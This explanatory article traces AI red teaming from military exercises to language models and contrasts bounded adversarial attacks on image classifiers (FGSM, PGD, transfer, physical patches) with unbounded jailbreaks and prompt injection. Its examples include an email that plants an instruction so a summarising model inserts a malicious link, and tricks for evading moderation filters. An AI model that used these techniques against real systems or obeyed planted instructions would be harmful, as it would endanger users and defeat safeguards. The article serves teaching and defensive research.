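# Red teaming large language models, and how it differs from red teaming computer vision systems

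## How red teaming moved from military exercises to AI systems

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, or as a user who runs into its faults by accident, and reporting what failed. Military planners did it first, computer security teams adopted it from them, and companies and governments have applied it to artificial intelligence since about 2018. In the early years, they mostly tested AI systems that sorted inputs, such as those that matched faces, flagged nudity or separated malware from harmless files. Since 2022 the usual target has been a large language model (LLM), which writes open-ended text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testers had to rebuild much of their practice for LLMs.

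### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in red teaming dates from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The method soon spread to questions other than combat. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, set up a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should get an experimental aircraft contract, and another early exercise modelled how an arms control treaty might be negotiated.

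Computer security adopted the military's red and blue teams, with the red team attacking a computer network. A company asks the red team to break into its network. The team looks for a way in, takes over one machine, searches it for passwords to others, and works towards an agreed target, such as a confidential file. Rules of engagement, set beforehand, specify which systems are off limits. The defenders, the blue team, usually get no warning, whereas in an ordinary penetration test everybody knows that the attack is coming. Afterwards the red team reports how it got in, so that the company can close that route. By 2014 Microsoft had a red team attacking its own cloud services. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* calls the strategy "Assume Breach", which means planning as if an intruder were already inside.

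### Classifiers, language models and how to attack them

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. An image classifier, for example, computes a score for each label ("cat", "stop sign", "nudity") and returns the one with the highest score. Developers train an LLM to continue text. From the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. An open-ended answer also has no correct label to check it against. Anyone who can see a stop sign can tell that a classifier was wrong to label it a yield sign, but if an LLM writes three paragraphs about a chemical, somebody has to read them and decide whether it failed.

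Both kinds of model are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers measure the loss, L, which is how far the model's output for an input x is from the output y they wanted. The gradient of L with respect to the weights is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the weights change. Developers use it to shift each weight slightly so that the loss falls, and they repeat this many times. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone, take the gradient with respect to x, and shift each pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The altered image, called an adversarial example, may look the same to a person but still get a wrong label from the model. In the best-known example, an image model labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

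To compute a gradient, an attacker needs the model's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Drawing on their experience on Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that most commercial AI systems allow only black-box access. Attackers commonly get around this by training their own copy of the model on the target's answers. They use the copy's weights to find attacks that work against it, then try those attacks on the original.

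A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer targeting someone who uses an LLM to summarise their emails. The scammer wants the victim to click on a malicious link. The scammer has no direct access to the model but can send the victim an email, and hides in it an instruction for the model to put the link in its summary. This can work because LLMs often fail to distinguish their instructions from the text they are meant to process. Planting instructions in outside text like this is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Microsoft's threat models also include people with no bad intentions, such as a chatbot user who runs into a fault.

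Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the resulting damage into security failures, such as stolen data and leaked passwords, and safety failures, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm in a model's output. In 2023, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divided the two slightly differently, by source of harm, defining safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction and security as defending a system against malicious actors. The two divisions mostly agree, but some cases are hard to classify. For example, Microsoft's scheme treats slipping a nude photograph past a moderation filter as model evasion, a security attack, though the harm lies in the content that other people then see.

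### The first AI red teams

Microsoft's AI red team was among the earliest. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it began in 2018, as does its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, in his SC Media column *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), whose reporter interviewed Siva Kumar, gives the date as 2019. The earlier date is better supported because it comes from people who were there. At first the team looked for traditional security holes and for evasion attacks, which are inputs crafted to slip past a model.

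In 2019 people posting nude pictures on Facebook found that they could fool its automatic moderation by laying dots or a grid over the skin. When Facebook caught on, they switched to other shapes and patterns, according to The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn*. This gave the company a public reason to start a red team, and by July 2020 it had an "AI Red Team" searching for such failures before users found them. It was also worried about its hate-speech detector, which could fail when a post mixed several languages. The users who fooled the moderation system had black-box access, a motive and plenty of time, and they did not need gradients. The people who began writing jailbreaks for chatbots a few years later were in much the same position.

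AI red teaming at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had its roots in computer vision. Mikel Rodriguez, who ran machine learning research there, had worked on AI for fifteen years, particularly on vision, and also led the AI red team of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, according to RSA Conference's *Dr. Mikel Rodriguez*. MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that fit that background: a small sticker on a lapel that makes a face recognition system mistake its wearer for someone else, and stickers on a stop sign that make a car's vision system read it as "yield". The article also describes a sound that a person hears as background noise but a voice assistant carries out as a command.

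In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It is a table of the steps and techniques that attackers use against machine learning (ML) systems, laid out like ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new format. In a survey reported in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Rodriguez told MITRE that the matrix started from real incidents because people who try to imagine every possible weakness never get anywhere.

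Those incidents spoil the tidy story in which AI red teaming began with pictures and moved on to words. The *Case Studies Page* that accompanied the matrix describes eleven. Only three are attacks on image or face recognition. Four concern language:

- Two researchers got past Proofpoint's email filter by training a copy of it on the scores that the filter left in email headers.
- Researchers at Berkeley built an imitation of commercial translation services and used it to find inputs that made Google Translate drop sentences or produce vulgar words.
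- Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay by feeding it abuse, which it learned from, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.
- Two researchers reproduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full version.

Two more cases concern malware detectors. In another case, an outsider gained access to the source code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, because a misconfigured server let anyone register an account. The intrusion involved no machine learning technique.

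The tidy account is more accurate if one counts only exercises by in-house red teams, of which the page lists three. MITRE's team defeated a commercial face identification service with a printed-style patch, and a Microsoft team made imperceptible changes to an image until a new product misclassified it. The third target was an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what seems to be the same exercise, as recounted by Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft in early 2021. The model assigned customers' programs to physical machines. The red team started with valid login details and found that anyone inside could read the training data. It built a rough copy of the model, worked out offline which requests would make the model overload a machine, and then sent those requests to the real service, which deprived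 other programs on the same hardware of resources.

Most of that attack was ordinary intrusion. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) drew the lesson that access control and permissions still protected machine learning systems most, even though researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacking machine learning in six years. Early red teams therefore drew on both the research literature, where the standard attack was a small change to an image, and conventional security practice, where it was a stolen password.

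By June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Microsoft and Google already had red teams for AI systems. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) describes how Amanda Minnich of Microsoft's team attacked a partner's machine learning system. Minnich tried to confuse it with a single image, then with several, and finally succeeded by replaying a sequence of images on a loop. The same team was also trying to steal models and reconstruct the private data used to train them. At Google, a group working on fairness would check whether an image classifier performed equally well across skin tones, a test that involves no attacker. The idea that a red team should look for harm to ordinary users is often credited to the chatbot era, but it was already in use before then.

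### The turn to language models

Researchers began applying the term to language models in papers published in 2022. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one language model to write test questions for another, while Anthropic had people attack the models. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually 41 of them, to probe its unreleased model GPT-4, according to *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. In October Microsoft assigned more than 20 of its own specialists to work on the raw model. ChatGPT, which made the subject famous, came out at the end of November, after the red teaming of GPT-4 had begun.

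Bing Chat, a search assistant built on GPT-4, followed in February 2023. More than 50 Microsoft specialists tested it in weekly rounds. The target had changed again, this time to an LLM that was connected to a search engine and read whatever web pages the search returned. Developers soon gave such models more tools and let them act on a user's behalf. LLMs that work this way are called agents.

When GPT-4 arrived, "the tool that we had changed; actually, it broke," Siva Kumar told CSO Online in 2026, adding that the team had to "retool completely" and rethink what red teaming an AI system meant. According to the SC Media column, the team's tooling, taxonomy of failures and processes all stopped working. Neither account names the tool or explains exactly what went wrong. The tool may have been Counterfit, which Microsoft had published in 2020 for automated attacks on AI systems. Software that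 attacks a classifier needs a result it can check, such as a changed label or a falling score, and the tool probably failed because free text offers nothing so definite. Chance probably made testing harder too. Microsoft explained to security professionals in 2023 that a prompt that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the next, so one failed try proves little.

Siva Kumar said that in 2019 the team's job was to imitate hostile states and other well-resourced intruders. With chatbots, the team also began to imitate what it calls a "teenager with a potty mouth", an attacker with no technical skill but a great deal of persistence. Its concerns grew to include the content that models write as well as their security.

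Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's AI red team expanded its scope, and their method suggests that it did not start over. Whenever possible, they classify attacks on LLMs under ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which grew out of the 2020 Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The earlier classification remained in use, with new entries added. Google also kept older attacks in scope. When it presented its AI red team in July 2023, it listed six types of attack: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, backdoors in a model, adversarial examples, poisoned data and theft of the model. Only prompt attacks are specific to the new generation of systems. Siva Kumar had already described model theft and the recovery of training data to a reporter a year earlier.

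For a time, the public meaning of "red teaming" narrowed. In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON took part in a contest, co-hosted by the White House, to make eight LLMs misbehave using typed prompts. CSET objected that red teaming was coming to mean clever prompting, which left out stolen models, poisoned data and every AI system that does not take instructions in words. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, from October of that year, is broad enough to address this objection. It covers harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, and extends the search for flaws to a system's data and applications. But it is so broad that two companies can both report that they red-teamed a model after doing quite different things.

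## Attacking an image classifier within a fixed bound

Vision researchers gave the attacker a much narrower task than these red teams had. An image x has a correct label y, and the classifier f gets it right. The attacker has to find a change δ that makes the classifier wrong, without moving any pixel value by more than a fixed amount ε:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A computer usually stores a colour pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to between 0 and 1 and often set ε at 8/255, so the attacker can move each number up or down by at most 8 of the original steps, about 3% of its range. The largest single change in δ is its ℓ∞ norm, so papers call this limit an ℓ∞ bound. Some papers instead limit the overall distance between the two images (the ℓ2 norm) or the number of altered pixels (ℓ0).

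The bound also determines the correct label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the definition assumes a small enough change does not alter the true label. If the original photograph shows a cat, so does every image within ε of it, and any other label is an error. A program can therefore score thousands of attacks without anyone looking at the images.

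An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because many of its categories are similar and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

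In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep networks misclassify some images, called adversarial examples, that look identical to ones they classify correctly. This was hard to reconcile with the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to any real number.

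Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation and a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Where the gradient is positive, the attacker raises the value by ε. Where it is negative, the attacker lowers the value by ε:

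x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Only the sign of each gradient matters, because the bound applies to every value separately. Moving even an unimportant pixel the full distance doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier. Take a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. To lower the score, the attacker reduces each value that has a positive weight and increases each value that has a negative one, always by 8/255. A single change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them push the same way. Together they lower it by

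ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

An image that scored 0.5, and so counted as a cat, now scores −0.46, though no pixel has visibly changed. (This calculation ignores the fact that values already at 0 or 1 can move only one way.) If each value instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by less than 0.02.

With n values and an average weight of size m, the score can shift by εmn, so images with more pixels are more vulnerable. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 values. If the weights stayed the same size, changes of the same 8/255 could shift its score by about 47.

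Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so the attack could use a much larger ε of 0.25 and people could still read the digits.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. One of their deeper MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The panda image that was misclassified as a gibbon had an ε of only 0.007. The attack has held up better than the near-linearity explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that divided the space of images into regions where a network is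 exactly linear. If the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one large step. Since a deep network is not linear, the best direction may change partway through that step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

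1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has ended up more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, and perhaps start again from another random point.

As a formula, with Π standing for the third step:

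xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Different starting points lead to different adversarial examples, so an attacker cannot be sure that a run has found the worst one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the standard test. The evidence was good, but it came from two datasets of small images and proved nothing about attackers who use other methods.

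One of the two datasets was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them, then attacked it at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
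| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Somebody who had tested this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by more than ten points.

### Attacks without the weights

The last two rows of the table show transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the target, as in the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes, even when their designs and training data differ. But it depends heavily on the substitute. Examples made on the ordinarily trained copy lowered the target's accuracy by barely one percentage point.

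An attacker can also learn from the target's outputs. If the target returns scores, the attacker can alter the image slightly, see whether the score for the correct label rises or falls, and estimate the gradient from the differences. Testing each of the 3,072 values up and down would take 6,144 queries for a single step, so practical versions alter many values at once in random patterns. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such attacks score-based. A decision-based attack needs only the final label. It typically starts from an image the classifier already mislabels and moves it little by little towards the original, backing off whenever the correct label returns.

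When researchers test a defence, they normally give the attacker the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

### Attacks on objects in front of a camera

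So far the attacker has set pixel values directly. Someone who holds a printed picture up to a camera cannot do that, because distance, angle and lighting alter every pixel. In a technique called expectation over transformation, the attacker makes many randomly rotated, resized or brightened versions of the image at each step, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average to adjust the image. The resulting pattern works under most of these changes. In 2017 Anish Athalye and three others used the technique to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

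Other researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier misread them, and made glasses with patterned frames that let the wearer impersonate someone else to a face recognition system. The changes to the signs were easy to see. These attacks are limited more by where the change can go (the surface of a sign, the frame of a pair of glasses) than by how large it is.

MITRE's red team combined several of these methods against the commercial face identification service mentioned earlier. According to the case study in ATLAS, the team logged in through a valid account but never had the product's weights. It built a substitute model from public data and used it to design a patch that would work under varied viewing conditions. When the team put the physical patch in view of the camera, the service returned the wrong identity.

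### Robust accuracy and the defences that failed

Researchers measure a classifier's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the bound. This figure can only overestimate resistance, because a better attack can lower it but never raise it. Random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate search. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

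Some published accuracy figures were impossible. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell what it showed. More often, the figures were possible but too high, because the people who proposed a defence had tested it with an attack unsuited to it.

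In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the methods they tested, taken from seven papers, for detecting and rejecting altered images. One method trained the classifier with an extra label for adversarial examples, and on MNIST it caught 98.5% of those made by an attacker who did not know about the method. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the protected classifier directly, looking for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label instead of the extra one. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues broke several combinations of detectors, which proved little stronger than their parts.

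The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven seemed strong because they denied the attacker a usable gradient, but they had not removed the adversarial examples. Some first cleaned up the image with a process that has no gradient. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step as normal and then compute the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. Others altered the image at random, and Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness with the technique used to make the turtle. They broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partly, leaving 55%. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. One of these, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy,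 about what they had reported.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. One is that FGSM beats an attack with many steps. Another is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. In both cases the stronger attack does worse, which should not happen if the search is working properly.

In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from recent conferences and broke them all using only known techniques, with simpler attacks than the defences' inventors had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how the new one differed. One of the thirteen kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the input made its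 output change abruptly and its gradients became useless. Attackers can often get around this with a score-based search, which does not need gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and they say that some of the techniques may still help, so these surveys do not show that every defence is worthless. But the robust accuracy published for a new defence in those years was usually wrong.

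### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, nonetheless argue that a fixed set of attacks gives a good estimate of robustness for most models, provided that they restrict which kinds of model they accept. They use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are improved forms of PGD, a third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses only queries, so it can expose a model that merely hides its gradients. The maintainers also invite people to submit stronger attacks on models already listed.

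In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labelled 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% under attack with a bound of 8/255. Its developers had added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. The second-ranked model had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, until an attack that accounted for its unusable gradients lowered its score to 73.10%. Three months later, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed that model as the most robust, at 75.28%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%.

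These are the best results. Bunzel found an average robust accuracy of 53.4% across 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. The models' accuracy on ordinary images averaged 12 points below that of the best classifier trained without regard to attacks, and nearly 8 points below that of ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design.

Progress has been slow. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 46% in 2017 to nearly 74%, but both leading models date from 2024, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes progress on RobustBench as having plateaued. The test has hardly changed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026)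 still uses it with an ε of 8/255.

### Whether anyone attacks this way

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) identified more than fifty papers in which the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small bound. Many of those papers presented their work as security research, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers had to make changes that nobody could detect.

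Real attackers can usually choose their own starting image and alter it as crudely as they like. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can try to evade software that recognises the footage by cropping it or filming a television screen, because their viewers will put up with the result. Anyone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning. An impostor facing both a guard and a face recognition camera would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses, since the mask might fool both. The Facebook users who laid dots over nude pictures needed the pictures to remain recognisable but did not care whether anyone noticed the dots.

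Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it changes many pixel values greatly, so the shifted image falls outside the bound.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how much protection a small bound gives against an attacker who ignores it. They used the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its bound of 0.3. The defence's accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, and half the time they found an error within six queries.

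Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the paper that introduced FGSM. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the earlier paper used the bounded attack as a toy problem because it was easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions optimised directly for the bounded test and did not seem to carry over.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the bounded attacker is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but they give two reasons to study it. A precise bound makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, since a single adversarial example within the bound disproves it. And a classifier that cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Robustness within the bound is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position*,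 and add that even the toy problem of robustness within a bound remains largely unsolved.

The argument is sound when the real attacker can do everything the bounded one can, for example when they upload an image file. It is weaker for an attacker who uses a physical sticker, because they cannot adjust each pixel the camera records. This attacker might fail against a classifier that a digital attacker would beat easily.

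Even where the condition is necessary, meeting it may do more harm than good. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench mislabels about one ordinary test image in 16. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison mislabels one in 200, so the defended RobustBench model is a much worse choice against this attacker.

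Goodfellow disagreed with the co-authors on this point, arguing that in security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that FGSM finds them very reliably. Whether to use a defended model then depends on how often an attacker is present. Goodfellow and other colleagues had compared one such model with an undefended one, and the defended model was preferable only if attackers using the bounded attack were present at least 7.1% of the time.

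## What counts as a successful attack, and what limits the attacker

In vision research, the bound ε limits how much an attacker can change an image, and keeps the change small enough that the correct label stays the same. Researchers who attack LLMs usually have no such bound and no correct answer to compare the output with. They start with something the model should never do and look for any input that makes the model do it.

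### The two problems in symbols

Against an image classifier, the attacker looks for a small change δ that produces a wrong label:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a set of tests for attacks on LLMs, start from a forbidden behaviour b, such as writing a program that secretly records what someone types. Against an LLM g, the attacker looks for an input x that satisfies

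c(g(x), b) = 1

Here g(x) is the model's output, and c is a judge (a person, a rule or another model) that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no original input or correct output, and x can be anything the model accepts.

Attacks on language models don't need a bound on how much the input changes, because a harmful output is a failure whatever the prompt, as Rando and colleagues explain. Whether an image classifier is wrong depends on its input. Somebody who replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and gets the answer "dog", has not attacked anything. Vision researchers therefore needed a rule to stop the attacker from changing what the picture shows, and a small ε roughly enforces that rule. Instructions for building a bomb, however, are harmful whether the prompt was a plain question, a short story or gibberish.

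Judging an output without its prompt is a simplification, since "Yes, you can mix those" may be good or dangerous advice depending on the question. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) acknowledge this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, but consider only outputs that are harmful regardless of the prompt.

Attackers with no limits were not a new idea. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

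- a given input, with changes that nobody can detect
- a given input, with any changes that preserve its content, as when someone streams a pirated boxing match
- any input that looks or sounds ordinary to a person, such as a voicemail that hides a command for a voice assistant
- any input that contains what the attacker needs, such as malware that still works
- any input at all

Most vision papers studied attacks at the top of this list, and a jailbreak typed by a user is at the bottom. Prompt injection can fall in between. For example, an email that carries a planted instruction has to look ordinary if the victim may read it.

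Without a limit on the attacker, researchers also lose a way to check their attacks. An attack that can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, since it can replace a cat with a dog. If it fails, the attack is probably faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check does not work for LLMs. The attacker is already unlimited, and automated attacks still fail on models that people manage to break. A failed attack may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

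A single successful input proves that a model can fail, but a red team usually wants many different ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, define the task as finding all prompts that draw an unsafe response. They train an LLM to write such prompts and reward it for variety. They ignore how unsafe a response is once it passes a threshold, because a program trained only to maximize the unsafety score tends to repeat the same few prompts. Vision researchers rarely have this problem, since they attack each image in a dataset and the images already differ.

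### HarmBench's comparison

Mazeika and colleagues sum up the differences in five rows:

| | Adversarial perturbations | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker searches for | Changes to an existing input | Test cases written from scratch |
| Inputs allowed | Those that keep the original meaning | All possible inputs |
| Size of the change | Bounded | Unbounded |
| Effect of adversarial training | Makes the model smoother | Restricts what the model can output |
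| Usual target | Discriminative models | Generative models |

The top three rows largely describe one difference, which is that the attacker no longer has an original to stay close to.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, differs between image classifiers and LLMs. Developers train a classifier to give the same label to every image within ε of the original, which makes the model "smooth", meaning that small changes to the input barely affect the output. Mazeika and colleagues instead penalised an LLM for assigning probability to the harmful text that an attack was meant to produce, and for assigning low probability to a fixed refusal. Neither penalty requires the LLM to give similar answers to similar prompts.

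In the last row, discriminative models are those that tell inputs apart, as classifiers do, and generative models produce text or images. The columns therefore differ in whether the model labels or generates, not in whether it handles pictures or words. Researchers have often attacked text classifiers by rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, and those attacks belong in the left-hand column. Conversely, 110 of HarmBench's 510 behaviours involve an image, such as a photograph of a lock with a request for help picking it. The attacks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on these included PGD, the standard attack from vision research.

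### Harder to define

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for computer vision. One difficulty they raise with defining them is that "harmful" has no formal definition, so somebody has to decide what the model must not do, whereas a vision researcher can take the correct label from a dataset.

Mazeika and colleagues started by having GPT-4 combine the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a summary. They then wrote by hand a list of behaviours that they judged to violate laws or widely held norms. They removed or altered requests that many people make for good reasons. Encryption code, for example, is needed for security software as well as ransomware. Whether such a request belongs on the list depends on who is likely to make it, which can't be determined from the model's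 output.

Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse to produce. In a hundred of HarmBench's behaviours, the attacker tries to make the model produce copyrighted text, but Schwinn and colleagues object that some developers never trained their models to withhold it. A model that prints a copyrighted passage may be behaving as its developer intended. A score that combines these behaviours with the others therefore reflects both the developer's policy and the model's resistance to attack.

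Even when everyone agrees on b, the formula counts attacks that nobody would care about. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, so the judge returns 1, but the user already had the text. Recent definitions still have this gap. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence, defines a jailbreak as any user prompt that elicits harmful or policy-violating content. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models, lets the attacker write any prompt and counts the attack as successful if a judge labels the response harmful or partly harmful.

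One way to close the gap is to measure what the attacker gains. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define the "uplift" on a set of harmful tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the help of a strong, guarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes by itself. Asking a model to repeat a text gives no uplift. Many published test questions may give little either. When one of HarmBench's creators searched Google for a sample of 20 behaviours from each of two earlier collections, about half turned out to be easy to find. For the HarmBench behaviours that come with a specific background document, the figure was zero. Uplift does not cover everything a developer worries about, though. A company may not want its chatbot to print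 a racial slur even if the user typed it first.

Questions about training data have also become vaguer. Researchers used to ask whether a particular photograph was in a classifier's training data, and the answer was yes or no. An LLM may be able to describe the plot of a Harry Potter novel after training on reviews and Wikipedia but not the book, so an accurate description doesn't show that the book was in its training data.

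### Harder to solve and to evaluate

The missing bound also affects defenders. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no change within ε alters the label of a given image. Such a proof is called a certificate. As Schwinn and colleagues describe, an attack shows that the output can change by at least a certain amount, and a certificate shows that it cannot change by more than another amount, so the largest possible change lies between the two. But a certificate covers a defined set of inputs, and a jailbreaker may use any input. Certificates for large image models were already weak or took a lot of computation, and LLMs are much larger.

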